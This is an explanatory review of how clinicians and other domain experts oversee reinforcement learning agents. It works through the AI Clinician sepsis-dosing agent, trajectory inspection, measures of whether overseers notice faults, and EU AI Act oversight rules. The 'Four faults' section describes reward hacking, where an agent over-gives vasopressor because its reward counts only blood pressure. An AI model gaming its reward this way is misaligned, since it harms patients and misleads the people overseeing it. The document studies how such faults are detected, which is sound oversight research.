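# Domain experts without machine-learning training as overseers of reinforcement learning agents

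## What the expert is asked to judge

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by scoring the results. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that have earned higher numbers. The method has produced champion chess programs, robots that grasp objects and software that suggests drug doses in intensive care, and companies also use it to train the language models behind chatbots. When an agent might be used in a hospital ward, a cockpit or a control room, somebody has to judge whether its behaviour is acceptable. That job tends to go to a clinician, pilot or operator who may have done the task for twenty years but has usually never studied how a program learns it.

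### How an agent learns to treat a patient

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. There is no settled answer on how much of each to give, or when. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) uses sepsis as its worked example and notes that clinicians still vary widely in how they treat it. A program could therefore do better, and the developers of the AI Clinician, a sepsis-dosing agent, set out to show this.

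When an agent chooses doses for a hospital patient, the *situation* is everything it receives about her: blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results, and the fluid she has already had. The *action* is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next few hours. She responds, new readings arrive, and the agent chooses again. The rule that turns a situation into an action is the *policy*, and the whole sequence, from admission to discharge or death, is a *trajectory*. In a small agent, the policy can be a table with one row for each type of patient. In a larger one, it is a neural network, and nobody can look up the reason for a dose in the numbers that make up the network.

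After each action a *reward function* puts out a number. Suppose it gives one point whenever her blood pressure sits in the target range, and a hundred points if she leaves hospital alive. Training aims at the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards in a trajectory, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The developer sets the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ close to 1, survival at the end of a long stay still strongly affects the choice of tonight's dose. With γ at one half, the hundred points for survival shrink to about a tenth of a point when they are ten decisions away, and the agent learns to focus on blood pressure. A clinician who is told only that the reward includes survival therefore knows little about how much survival affects the agent's choices.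 The choice of rewards matters as much as the discount. Gottesman and colleagues point out that a developer could aim to get patients off the ventilator soon or to prevent permanent organ damage, and these goals may lead to different treatments.

Letting an agent learn to treat patients by trial and error would endanger them, so medical agents mostly learn from records of what doctors did. Developers then use such records to estimate how well the new policy would have done, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. Most methods give past patients more weight the more closely their doctors' decisions match those the policy would have made. Each additional decision is another chance to differ, so the number of close matches falls quickly. For one sepsis policy and a cohort of 3,855 patients, Gottesman and colleagues found that the effective sample size, the number of patients the estimate effectively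 relied on, was a few dozen.

### Four faults behind one strange dose

If the developer rewards only blood pressure, the agent can learn to give too much vasopressor, because the reading improves at once and the reward function doesn't account for the later harm. This can happen even when the training works perfectly, since the fault is in the reward function. Behaviour that scores well on the reward function but fails to do what its designers wanted is called *reward hacking*.

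*Model exploitation* can occur even when the reward function is sensible. The policy looks good only because the model or data that developers use to train or evaluate it is misleading. Gottesman and colleagues describe an example from sepsis records. Severely ill patients may get fluids earlier than healthier ones and still do worse because they were sicker. An analysis that leaves out severity will link early fluids to bad outcomes. An agent that learns from it may withhold fluids, and an evaluation that also leaves out severity will rate that policy well. Training makes the problem worse because it compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimated value, and the highest of many noisy estimates is quite likely to be an overestimate.

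In principle, one could distinguish reward hacking from model exploitation by treating real patients with the policy and adding up the score. The policy would achieve its predicted score if it were hacking the reward, but would fall short if it were exploiting a faulty model.

A policy may also be sound in the setting where it learned but *fail in new situations*, such as at a different hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if treatment standards have shifted. Other failures come from *plain error* of the kind any software project has, such as a blood pressure in the wrong field, a dose in the wrong unit, or a training run that ended too early. Gottesman and colleagues mention mistakes in recording or preprocessing that corrupt the reward signal.

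The doctor at the bedside sees only a recommended vasopressor dose that looks too high, which any of the four causes could have produced. She can be right to refuse it without knowing which cause is responsible. The cause hardly matters for tonight's patient, but it matters for later patients because the remedy depends on it. The remedy may be a new reward function, a new evaluation that includes the missing variables, a ban on using the agent in that hospital, or a one-line correction to the code. Noticing a fault and diagnosing it are separate tasks, and an experiment can test one without the other.

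A strange dose is not always a mistake. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, and the ideal targets for resuscitation are still unknown, so the agent's doses can't be checked against a known correct treatment. But the doctor has reason to take her surprise seriously, because the recommendations that surprise her most will often be the ones with the fewest matching patients in the recorded data. Off-policy evaluation is most reliable when the new policy stays close to existing practice, which is why Gottesman and colleagues think recorded data is better suited to refining treatments than to discovering new ones.

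### What the domain expert knows and does not know

A *domain expert* here is someone who is skilled at the agent's task but has no training in machine learning. The expert knows the task's purpose, its norms, and when a good practitioner departs from them. The expert also knows what is physically plausible. For example, an intensive-care doctor who sees a failing kidney recover within minutes in a simulated case will suspect the simulator, regardless of the agent's score.

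The expert usually does not know how the developers defined the score or what data the agent saw, but a short written summary could supply both. It is harder to teach an intuition for how training exploits flaws in the score. If the formula leaves any shortcut to a high score, a long enough search will tend to find it. A doctor who thinks of the agent as a junior colleague will look for the mistakes junior colleagues make, which may not include giving too much vasopressor to make the chart look good.

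Writers on oversight disagree about how much the lack of machine-learning training matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the typical overseer as either a domain expert, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or an "oversight expert" trained to detect AI failures. On that account, medical or flying skill is enough to qualify someone. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) also give domain experts the job of evaluating outputs and leave technical monitoring to developers. But they add that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific competence, including an understanding of how models behave and go wrong, which domain experts without machine-learning training lack.

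*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that developers often build these systems to do better than human experts, yet those same experts end up supervising them. If an agent is better than a doctor on average, her disagreement is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be if the agent were poor. It is still evidence, because the agent can be badly wrong about one patient.

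Many experiments in this area have tested students or online workers, often with a simple video game rather than a professional task such as hospital care. Like the domain experts, these participants have no machine-learning training, but they also don't have years of experience in a field. The results apply to domain experts only to the extent that the task did not draw on expertise.

### Inspecting, intervening, supplying the reward

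An expert may judge an agent at three points, the first of which is before deployment. The expert reads recorded or simulated trajectories, watches selected clips, perhaps looks at explanations of single decisions, and gives an opinion on the whole policy. The expert has time to think, and no patient is at risk. But someone else has usually chosen what to show, and a policy that fails in one situation out of a thousand can appear faultless in a sample of fifty.

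Once the agent is in use, the expert accepts, changes or stops its actions one at a time. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and break it into steps that can each fail. The relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is still feasible in the time left. An intensive-care doctor can refuse a dose, for example, but if the earlier doses aren't on her screen, she may not realize that it is the fourth increase in a row. Gaube and colleagues also list human limits that decades of research on automation have documented, including that people are poor at watching passively for long periods.

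The expert can also supply the reward, by helping to write the formula, by saying which of two trajectories is better, or by drawing up a list of criteria for graders. Gottesman and colleagues state that rewards in healthcare require clinician input. A doctor who writes a careless reward introduces a fault that the agent may then exploit (reward hacking), whereas overlooking a fault during an inspection leaves the agent as it was.

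One person can do more than one of these jobs. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its errors and reports the patterns she notices to the people who can retrain it. Reporting is easy to neglect, but it is how clinicians pass their suspicions to somebody who can find the cause.

### Measuring whether experts notice

Suppose an expert reviews a set of recommendations, some of them bad by a standard fixed in advance, and flags those she would stop. Two proportions describe the result:

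hit rate (H) = bad recommendations flagged ÷ all bad recommendations

false-alarm rate (F) = acceptable recommendations flagged ÷ all acceptable recommendations

Either one alone is nearly worthless. An expert who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore propose borrowing signal detection theory from psychology, which separates *sensitivity*, how well a person can tell errors from acceptable outputs, from *response bias*, how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

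d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a bell curve. The idea behind it is that every recommendation causes the expert some amount of suspicion, that bad ones cause more on average, and that she flags whatever exceeds her private threshold. Then d′ is the gap between the two averages. At zero she is guessing. If she lowers her threshold, H and F both rise and d′ stays put. The threshold has its own measure, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive for a person reluctant to flag. All this assumes two bell curves of equal width, and the formula for d′ breaks down when H or F is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers adjust such values slightly.

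The distinction matters in practice. A training course that only makes doctors warier will raise their hit rate, so a study that reports only hits will make the course look successful even though the doctors have become no better at telling good doses from bad.

Sometimes the expert instead reads through an agent's record and lists whatever seems wrong. Then nobody can count the acceptable things she left unmentioned, and there is no false-alarm rate. Researchers use two other measures:

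recall = real faults reported ÷ all real faults present

precision = real faults reported ÷ all faults reported

Recall is the same measure as the hit rate, and calculating it requires a complete list of the agent's faults. No such list exists for a real agent, which is why many experimenters use a *planted flaw*, a defect they add, or select and exaggerate, so that they know the right answer. However, a planted flaw may be easier to see than any flaw that training would produce.

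Precision depends on something outside the expert altogether. If a share p of all recommendations is bad, the share of her alarms that are correct is

precision = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

When faults are rare, most alarms are false unless the false-alarm rate F is about as small as the fault rate p or smaller. An expert whose alarms are mostly correct in a study where half the clips are bad can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a ward where almost none are, even with the same skill and the same threshold.

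People also search differently when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold, and trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the real share of targets in cancer screening and baggage checks well below 1%, and its meta-analysis examines how such rarity shifts people's thresholds. These studies involve searching images, which is different from judging a treatment policy. Still, doctors who see a hundred sensible doses in a row would probably be less alert than participants who know that a flaw is coming.

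### The legal duty of competent oversight

In the European Union, the law will require human oversight of some of these agents. The AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview says include safety components in critical infrastructure and in products such as surgical robots. *Article 14*, in the Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

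The European Commission's text of *Article 26* also obliges the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support them, and to suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Neither article specifies whether the competence must be in medicine or in machine learning. A doctor could hardly meet the requirement to understand an agent's limitations with medical knowledge alone.

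As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management. For pilots, the regulation requires only that future civil aviation rules on AI safety components take into account the group of requirements containing Article 14. It also loosened a general duty on employers, who previously had to ensure that staff who work with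 AI were literate in it and now have to take measures to support that literacy.

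## Clinicians reading recorded and simulated patient histories

Doctors often judge each other's work from charts, and they can judge an agent the same way, by comparing what happened to a patient with what the agent would have advised. Two outside groups have tried this with the AI Clinician, the sepsis-dosing agent, after rebuilding it from hospital records. One published a single alarming chart, and the other used charts to decide which statistics to compute.

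### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) trained its agent on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and recent treatment. A clustering program then sorted the steps into 750 groups, or states, with similar readings. The agent gives the same advice for any two patients in the same state, even if one has just had heart surgery and the other has pneumonia.

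At each step the agent picks one of 25 dose combinations, made from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. It receives no reward until the record ends, even when the patient's blood pressure looks good. The reward is then +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

To find out which doses lead where, the developers counted. For every state and dose, they took the share of past patients who moved to each other state over the next four hours and treated those shares as probabilities. Leaving aside the discount factor, the value of giving dose a in state s is the average value of the places it led to:

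Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved to state s′, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, which is +100 or −100 once the record ends. The program picks the dose with the highest Q for each state, recalculates the values, and repeats until no choice changes.

With 750 states and 25 doses, the agent had 18,750 combinations to learn about. The training set held 13,666 stays of about 14 steps each, so each combination would have had only about ten examples even if doctors had spread their choices evenly. They did not, so the agent had fewer examples of unusual doses to learn from.

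The developers built 500 versions of the agent and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. On records from 128 other hospitals, its median estimated value was 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, against 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and patients would have spent 30% of the time on vasopressors instead of 17%.

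### An early critique and the developers' reply

A few months later, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) wrote that one of the published results "does not pass the smell test". A policy of never giving either drug had scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions.

The developers answered in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). Off-policy evaluation relies on patients whose doctors made the same decisions as the policy. For a no-drug policy, these were the healthiest patients, who never needed a drug.

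Jeter and colleagues suspected that the same thing inflated the agent's score. If the agent disagrees with doctors about the sickest patients, those patients drop out of its score, while their deaths still count against the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the agent gives more vasopressor than the doctors, so its score can't come from untreated patients. That rules out only the crudest version of the complaint, because an agent that overtreats dying patients also disagrees with their doctors, so few of those patients count in its score.

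Jeter and colleagues also charted one patient's case in their own reconstruction. The patient's mean arterial pressure (the average pressure over a heartbeat) stayed below the recommended 65 mmHg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, and the agent advised no treatment. The critics concluded that the agent had not learned the connection between low blood pressure and the need for drugs, and they blamed the reward for ignoring short-term goals.

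Komorowski and colleagues objected that the agent in the chart was not theirs. The critics had used 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. Komorowski's group also rejected "proof-by-example", arguing that any policy will look strange for some patient. They read the chart differently because the patient's real doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggested to the group some circumstance that the data didn't show. On the reward, they cited trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and argued that treating patients to reach good numbers can harm them in the long run.

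Two teams with medical expertise looked at the same fifteen hours and disagreed about whether they showed a fault. The developers were right that one chart from a different agent proves little. They conceded that four-hour steps are coarse, which was another of the critics' complaints. Within one step, a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary may then show a patient with normal pressure on vasopressors, and an agent could learn that giving vasopressors at normal pressure is good practice. The developers also stressed that the agent was not ready for use on patients. Later work added penalties for hazardous doses and tested whether physicians would stop the agent's unsafe advice.

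### Trajectory inspection

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, made better use of single charts by forming suspicions from unusual patients and then checking each one against the whole data set. They also ran the developers' published code on the same database, with 20,090 stays, which avoids most of the objections to the earlier reconstruction.

A doctor can't read 20,000 charts, so the method starts with two rules for choosing which ones to review. The first selects states where the agent's treatment is surprisingly aggressive, meaning that its preferred dose is much heavier than doctors' usual choice and one they chose at most 1% of the time in that state. The second selects surprisingly good outcomes. The researchers simulated five stays for every patient in the test set, beginning from the same starting state, and picked the starting states where the simulated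 patients did far better than the real ones.

The simulation uses the same table of probabilities used to train the agent. The program looks up the agent's dose for the current state, draws the next state at random according to the table, and repeats until the patient reaches one of the two end points or 20 steps have passed. Each run is a prediction of what would happen under the agent's care, and because the draws are random, five runs produce five different histories.

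The doctor then reads these simulated histories beside the real chart and the clinical notes, which the agent never had. The notes can explain why the patient was in intensive care, what the doctors were worried about and how the stay ended, which helps the doctor judge whether the predicted recovery makes sense for that patient.

### The heart-surgery patient

Fifteen states met the 1% rule. Ji and colleagues chose one in which the patient's readings were mostly normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The data contained this state 632 times. The most common treatment, given 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 ml of fluid over four hours, a minimal amount that does little more than keep the line open. The agent advised 848 ml of fluid plus vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, which doctors had given six times in this state.

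One patient who passed through this state had come to intensive care after a coronary bypass. About 8 hours into her stay, her doctors started fluids and vasopressors, which they soon reduced. At about 12 hours, the radiology notes mentioned signs of fluid in her lungs. By 24 hours she was awake and breathing without a ventilator. The next day her doctors were giving her diuretics to remove fluid, and she went home on the fifth day in good condition.

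The simulations began 20 hours into her stay, when she was recovering well. The agent restarted both drugs at larger doses, which would probably have raised the risk of more fluid in her lungs. The developers had defended the agent's frequent use of vasopressors as a deliberate strategy of giving low doses to more patients, citing a randomised trial in which early vasopressors improved control of shock. But this woman was not in shock, and there was no reason in her notes to support her blood pressure.

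The predicted consequences were odd too. In two of the five simulations she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most of the five she was still on the drug when she left. Doctors wean patients off vasopressors and watch them before letting them leave. Her simulated blood pressure did not respond properly either. Vasopressors act within half an hour, and in her real chart the pressure rose at the next reading after a dose. In one simulation she received a very large dose, 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute, between hours 32 and 36, but her pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44.

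An agent would recommend the heavy treatment because all six patients who had received it survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who had received the usual drip. But if the heavy treatment made no difference and each of the six had the same 92% chance of survival, all six would still have survived about 60% of the time. Zero deaths in six patients is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true death rate of nearly 40%. The formula for Q does not account for how many patients each average is based on. The developers' code discarded any dose that doctors had given fewer than five times in a state, but the heavy treatment had been given six times, just enough to be kept.

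Ji and colleagues then checked whether this case was unusual. They took the 100 states where the agent's choice was rarest among doctors, which made up 26.2% of steps in the training data. In those states, doctors had chosen the agent's dose an average of 6.4 times, compared with 154.5 times for their own most common choice. That most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of the 100 states. The agent recommended vasopressor in 87, and in 49 of those the dose was in the upper half of the doses that doctors give.

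These figures also bear on the claim in the developers' reply that the agent does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. Komorowski and colleagues had supported this claim by showing that the suggested dose accounted for more than 5% of doctors' decisions in 513 of the 750 states, but in the other 237 it accounted for 5% or less.

### The lung-cancer patient

The rule about surprisingly good outcomes selected a man who had collapsed before admission. His doctors ruled out a heart attack, found a large amount of fluid around his right lung and drained more than a litre of it. A tumour behind the fluid was later diagnosed as stage IIIA lung cancer. The doctors supported his circulation and treated his pneumonia, then began to reduce his vasopressors after 44 hours. Twelve days after the recorded data end, he, his family and the doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment, and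 he died soon afterwards.

In all five simulations, the patient was alive 90 days later. He left intensive care within four hours in two of them and within twelve hours in another, although the average stay is 3.3 days. The agent had given him a restrained course of fluids and vasopressor, which could not have cured his cancer.

The agent's 750 states contained no information about the tumour. In their guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues advise readers of any such study to ask first whether the program had every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions, and this one did not. Ji and colleagues add that the reward may also have been wrong for him. His doctors may already have been putting his comfort first while the agent was still maximising survival.

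A doctor can see from the notes alone that the prediction is absurd, but it is harder to say what that implies about the policy. Perhaps no dosing could have saved the man, so the simulation can be wrong about him without the recommended doses being harmful. Harm would result if the training data included many such patients and the agent drew conclusions about drugs from deaths that had other causes.

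### From a doctor's suspicion to a cause in the data

Both patients had left intensive care implausibly early in some of the simulations. To find out whether the agent's unusual doses were responsible, Ji and colleagues simulated patients under the doctors' policy instead. If the table of probabilities described the data well, the lengths of these simulated stays should have been distributed in about the same way as the real ones, but they weren't. The real lengths had a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with a large group of patients still in intensive care when the record stopped. In the simulations, the shortest stays were the most common, and longer stays were steadily less common.

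This happened because the developers had cut off every record after 20 steps and then added an artificial final move to "alive at 90 days" or "dead at 90 days". A patient who was critically ill at step 20 and survived after weeks more treatment therefore appeared to go straight from critical illness to survival. The agent's model used only the patient's current state, not the step number, so it gave a critically ill patient at step 2 the same chance of moving immediately to survival.

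Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the model, had tested its fit by simulating 2.5 million patients, and it had passed. Mortality was 22.47% in the simulation and 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. But Ji and colleagues point out that averages can hide this kind of mismatch. Suppose every simulated patient has a 1 in 14 chance of leaving at each step. The average stay is then 14 steps, close to the average in the data, but about a quarter of patients leave within the first 16 hours.

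The other suspicion was about patients who left while still on vasopressors. In the training data, 4.9% of the stays that ended in discharge and survival ended that way. Among simulated stays with the same ending, it was 52.8%, and in 31.2% the dose was large. Part of the gap must come from the agent's general fondness for vasopressors, because the simulated patients were getting its doses and the real ones were not. Ji and colleagues traced the rest, tentatively, to two features of the data:

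- The data record the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step. A patient who needed the drug for the first half hour, recovered and left at the end of the step would appear to have left on it.
- Among the 1,714 patients whose records stopped at the cut-off and who later survived, 10.3% were on vasopressors at that moment. The artificial final move turned them into discharges.

The paper doesn't record who said what during the review, but the knowledge each step required suggests who contributed what. It took medical training to know how fast vasopressors act, that patients don't normally leave intensive care on them, and that fluids don't treat lung cancer. Finding the cut-off rule instead required knowing how the developers had prepared the data and comparing thousands of real and simulated stays.

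The engineers could have calculated the 52.8% in a few lines of code without any doctor, but the developers' own checks had covered mortality and average length. Clinicians suggested looking at the share of patients leaving on vasopressors, which only seems worth calculating to someone who knows it should be close to zero.

The review covered two patients, and Ji and colleagues describe their main result as "necessarily qualitative". One of the paper's four authors, Sanjat Kanjilal, is a physician, so the medical reading was not an independent test. The team also knew the earlier criticisms, including the one about four-hour steps. The share of faults that the review found is unknown. The two rules may be an efficient way to find faults, but the study can't show that because nobody compared the selected charts with randomly chosen ones.

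### Replaying the same patient with the same luck

Trajectory inspection starts each simulation with fresh random draws, so it predicts what would happen to a patient in that state. An earlier method, from Oberst and Sontag's *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), tries to estimate what would have happened to the specific patient in the record by holding fixed the chance factors that affected that patient and changing only the treatment.

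Data alone can't settle such a question, so the method has to assume an answer. Suppose one dose kills 40 of 100 similar patients, and a second dose would have killed only 20. If the second dose would have killed no one who survived the first, it would have saved 20 of the 40 who died, so the chance that it would have saved any one of them is 50%. But the same totals are possible if the second dose would have saved all 40 and killed 20 of the 60 survivors, and then the chance is 100%.

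Oberst and Sontag assume that the next state is the one with the highest score. The score for each possible state j is log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the state's probability and gⱼ is a random number drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. To replay a patient, the program draws random numbers that would have produced what really happened, holds them fixed, and recomputes the scores with the probabilities for the agent's dose. The patient can then end up in a different state only if that state's probability has risen relative to that of the state he really reached. In the example with 100 patients, this gives the 50% answer. The rule is reasonable, but no data could confirm it, and a doctor reading the replay cannot see its influence.

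They tested the idea on a simulated sepsis ward with a planted flaw. Patients had four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and they went home, for a reward of +1, when all four were normal and all treatment had stopped. Death cost −1. The "doctor" in the records was a program that knew everything about the simulator and made a random choice 5% of the time. The researchers then hid glucose and diabetes from the agent and trained it on 1,000 recorded histories. To see how much the hidden information mattered, they repeated the exercise with nothing hidden. These are the average rewards over 100 repetitions:

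| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment in the records | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent, estimated by reweighting the training records | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Agent, estimated by reweighting new records | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Agent, estimated by simulating from the learned model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Agent, true reward | −0.27 | −0.19 |

Two of the estimates make the agent with hidden information look much better than the recorded treatment, although it is much worse. To find out why, Oberst and Sontag replayed all 1,000 histories in one run and picked out the 10% in which the patient had died but the model predicted that the agent would probably have saved them. In the example they show, the agent would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. Low glucose is uncommon, so patients in the records with three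 normal signs usually went home when treatment stopped.

A doctor with the full chart would presumably notice the glucose, but no doctor took part, and the researchers knew what they had hidden. The right-hand column also suggests that finding the flaw would not have fixed the agent. With glucose and diabetes visible, its true reward rose only from −0.27 to −0.19, well within the uncertainty. Oberst and Sontag say that they can't separate the effects of hidden variables from those of small samples. If an expert had found the missing glucose and engineers had added it, they could easily have believed that they had solved the problem.

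### Checking the records that an estimate depends on

A doctor can also inspect the evidence *for* a policy and leave the policy itself aside. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, look for single steps in the records that have an outsized effect on the estimated value. They define the influence of step j as

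influence = |v without step j − v| ÷ |v|

where v is the policy's estimated value from all the data. If removing one four-line entry from thousands would change the estimate by more than 5%, a doctor should look at it and say whether it is typical of real patients.

An intensive-care specialist reviewed the steps this method flagged in records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six of 6,863 steps. One, which alone had an influence of 29%, showed a steep drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The specialist saw that in the surrounding hours the patient was alert, with normal urine output and otherwise stable pressure, and concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another step, the patient deteriorated suddenly but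 treatment appeared only at the next time point, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp.

When the researchers replaced the suspicious reading with the patient's last normal value and moved the late treatments one step earlier, neither step was influential any more. This shows that the estimate had depended on the original reading and timing, but not that the specialist was right about them, since nobody could go back and check the monitor or the clock. A specialist who corrects whatever looks medically odd could also gradually remove the cases that contradict current practice, making the estimate steadier but no more accurate.

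The task suits domain experts well because they don't need to judge the agent or how it learned. But the estimate can be wrong even when no steps are influential, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that their checks are not exhaustive. For instance, the bias from unrecorded illness severity is spread over thousands of steps that look ordinary.

### Reading only the decisions on which doctors differ

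In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the policy small enough for a doctor to read in full. They reasoned that an agent has little to offer where doctors agree, so they searched for groups of similar patients who had received different treatments. They found 19 such groups among 102,844 time points at which patients had low blood pressure. In each group, the agent chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors, without specifying a dose. Outside these groups, it follows common practice.

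This prevents one of the faults that Ji and colleagues detected, because a treatment with six precedents would be too rare to become an option. The effective sample sizes for estimating the policy's value are also larger, above 700 compared with a few hundred or fewer in earlier attempts on the same data. However, the agent can't discover anything that doctors aren't already doing fairly often.

There were only 19 recommendations, so the team could discuss each one. In one group, patients had borderline low blood pressure but otherwise reassuring readings. Doctors tended to give them vasopressors, while two of the three versions of the agent recommended waiting, and the team thought the agent might be right. In two other groups, the agent recommended both drugs for patients who had already received large doses of vasopressor. Patients in one of these groups had also received large amounts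 of fluid. Doctors had been more hesitant, perhaps because they feared fluid in the lungs, and the team marked these cases for further investigation.

Most troublingly, two versions of the agent advised doing nothing for the two groups with the lowest blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were likely to die regardless of treatment, so the algorithm found little benefit in it. That may be true, but the agent could also have learned to recommend this from records that didn't fully capture how sick the patients were. The summary makes the recommendation easy to notice, but a doctor can't tell from it which explanation is correct.

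Zhang and colleagues hoped that clinical notes would help explain why doctors had disagreed with the agent, and reviewed the notes of 50 patients for whom this had happened. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for particular actions. The lung-cancer patient's notes had been decisive because they contained a diagnosis. Notes are much less useful for finding out why a doctor chose one drug over another, which a reviewer often needs to know before calling the agent's choice a mistake.

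### How a 2026 review ranks this kind of evidence

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the evidence for a medical agent into six rungs. Developers first have to show that they formulated the problem sensibly, then that past records can support the comparison, and then that the policy has a higher estimated value. The next three rungs are stress tests, prospective studies in real workflows, and monitoring after deployment. Higher rungs depend on the lower ones and don't replace them.

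Zhao lists review by stakeholders as typical evidence for the lowest rung, formulation. Some of Ji and colleagues' findings belong there, such as those about the four-hour steps and a reward that may not have suited a dying patient. Their follow-up statistics on rare doses and cut-off records fit the second rung, where Zhao places checks for missing data and thin coverage. Chart review can't show how an agent performs with new patients or what doctors do with its advice, so even a flawless review would leave the agent four rungs short of the top.

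The review also warns that the plausibility of an after-the-fact explanation is not evidence that it is true. A doctor reviewing charts can invent a good medical reason for a dose the agent recommends only because six patients happened to do well on it, or dismiss a sound recommendation because no reason comes to mind. Zhao's ladder is one author's proposal, based on a selective reading of the literature, and it doesn't measure how often either mistake happens. It does call for developers to publish the policies they rejected and the conditions under which a chosen policy becomes unacceptable. Reviewers of the next sepsis agent would then at least know which faults to look for first.

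## Video clips and explanations in tests with a known flaw or goal

Researchers who plant a flaw in an agent, or train several agents for different goals, can score reviewers' answers, which Ji and colleagues could not do with the sepsis agent. The researchers ask people which agent is broken or what an agent is trying to do. Most of these experiments use video games, which agents can learn with little computation and people can pick up in five minutes. Participants usually get help beyond the raw footage, such as selected clips or a picture marking what the agent reacted to.

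### How a program picks the clips

An agent may play a thousand games, more than anyone will watch, so a *policy summary* represents its behavior with a short set of clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) defines it as k trajectories, each with l consecutive situations and the actions the agent took in them. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, picks the clips using the agent's own estimates of how much its choice of action matters.

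Q(s, a) is again the value of taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the importance of a situation as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the best and the worst available action. The program calculates this at every step while the agent plays. If the new situation is more important than the least important one in the summary, it takes that one's place, along with a few neighbouring steps so that the viewer gets a clip and not a still. For a driving agent, a busy junction would score high and an empty road would score low.

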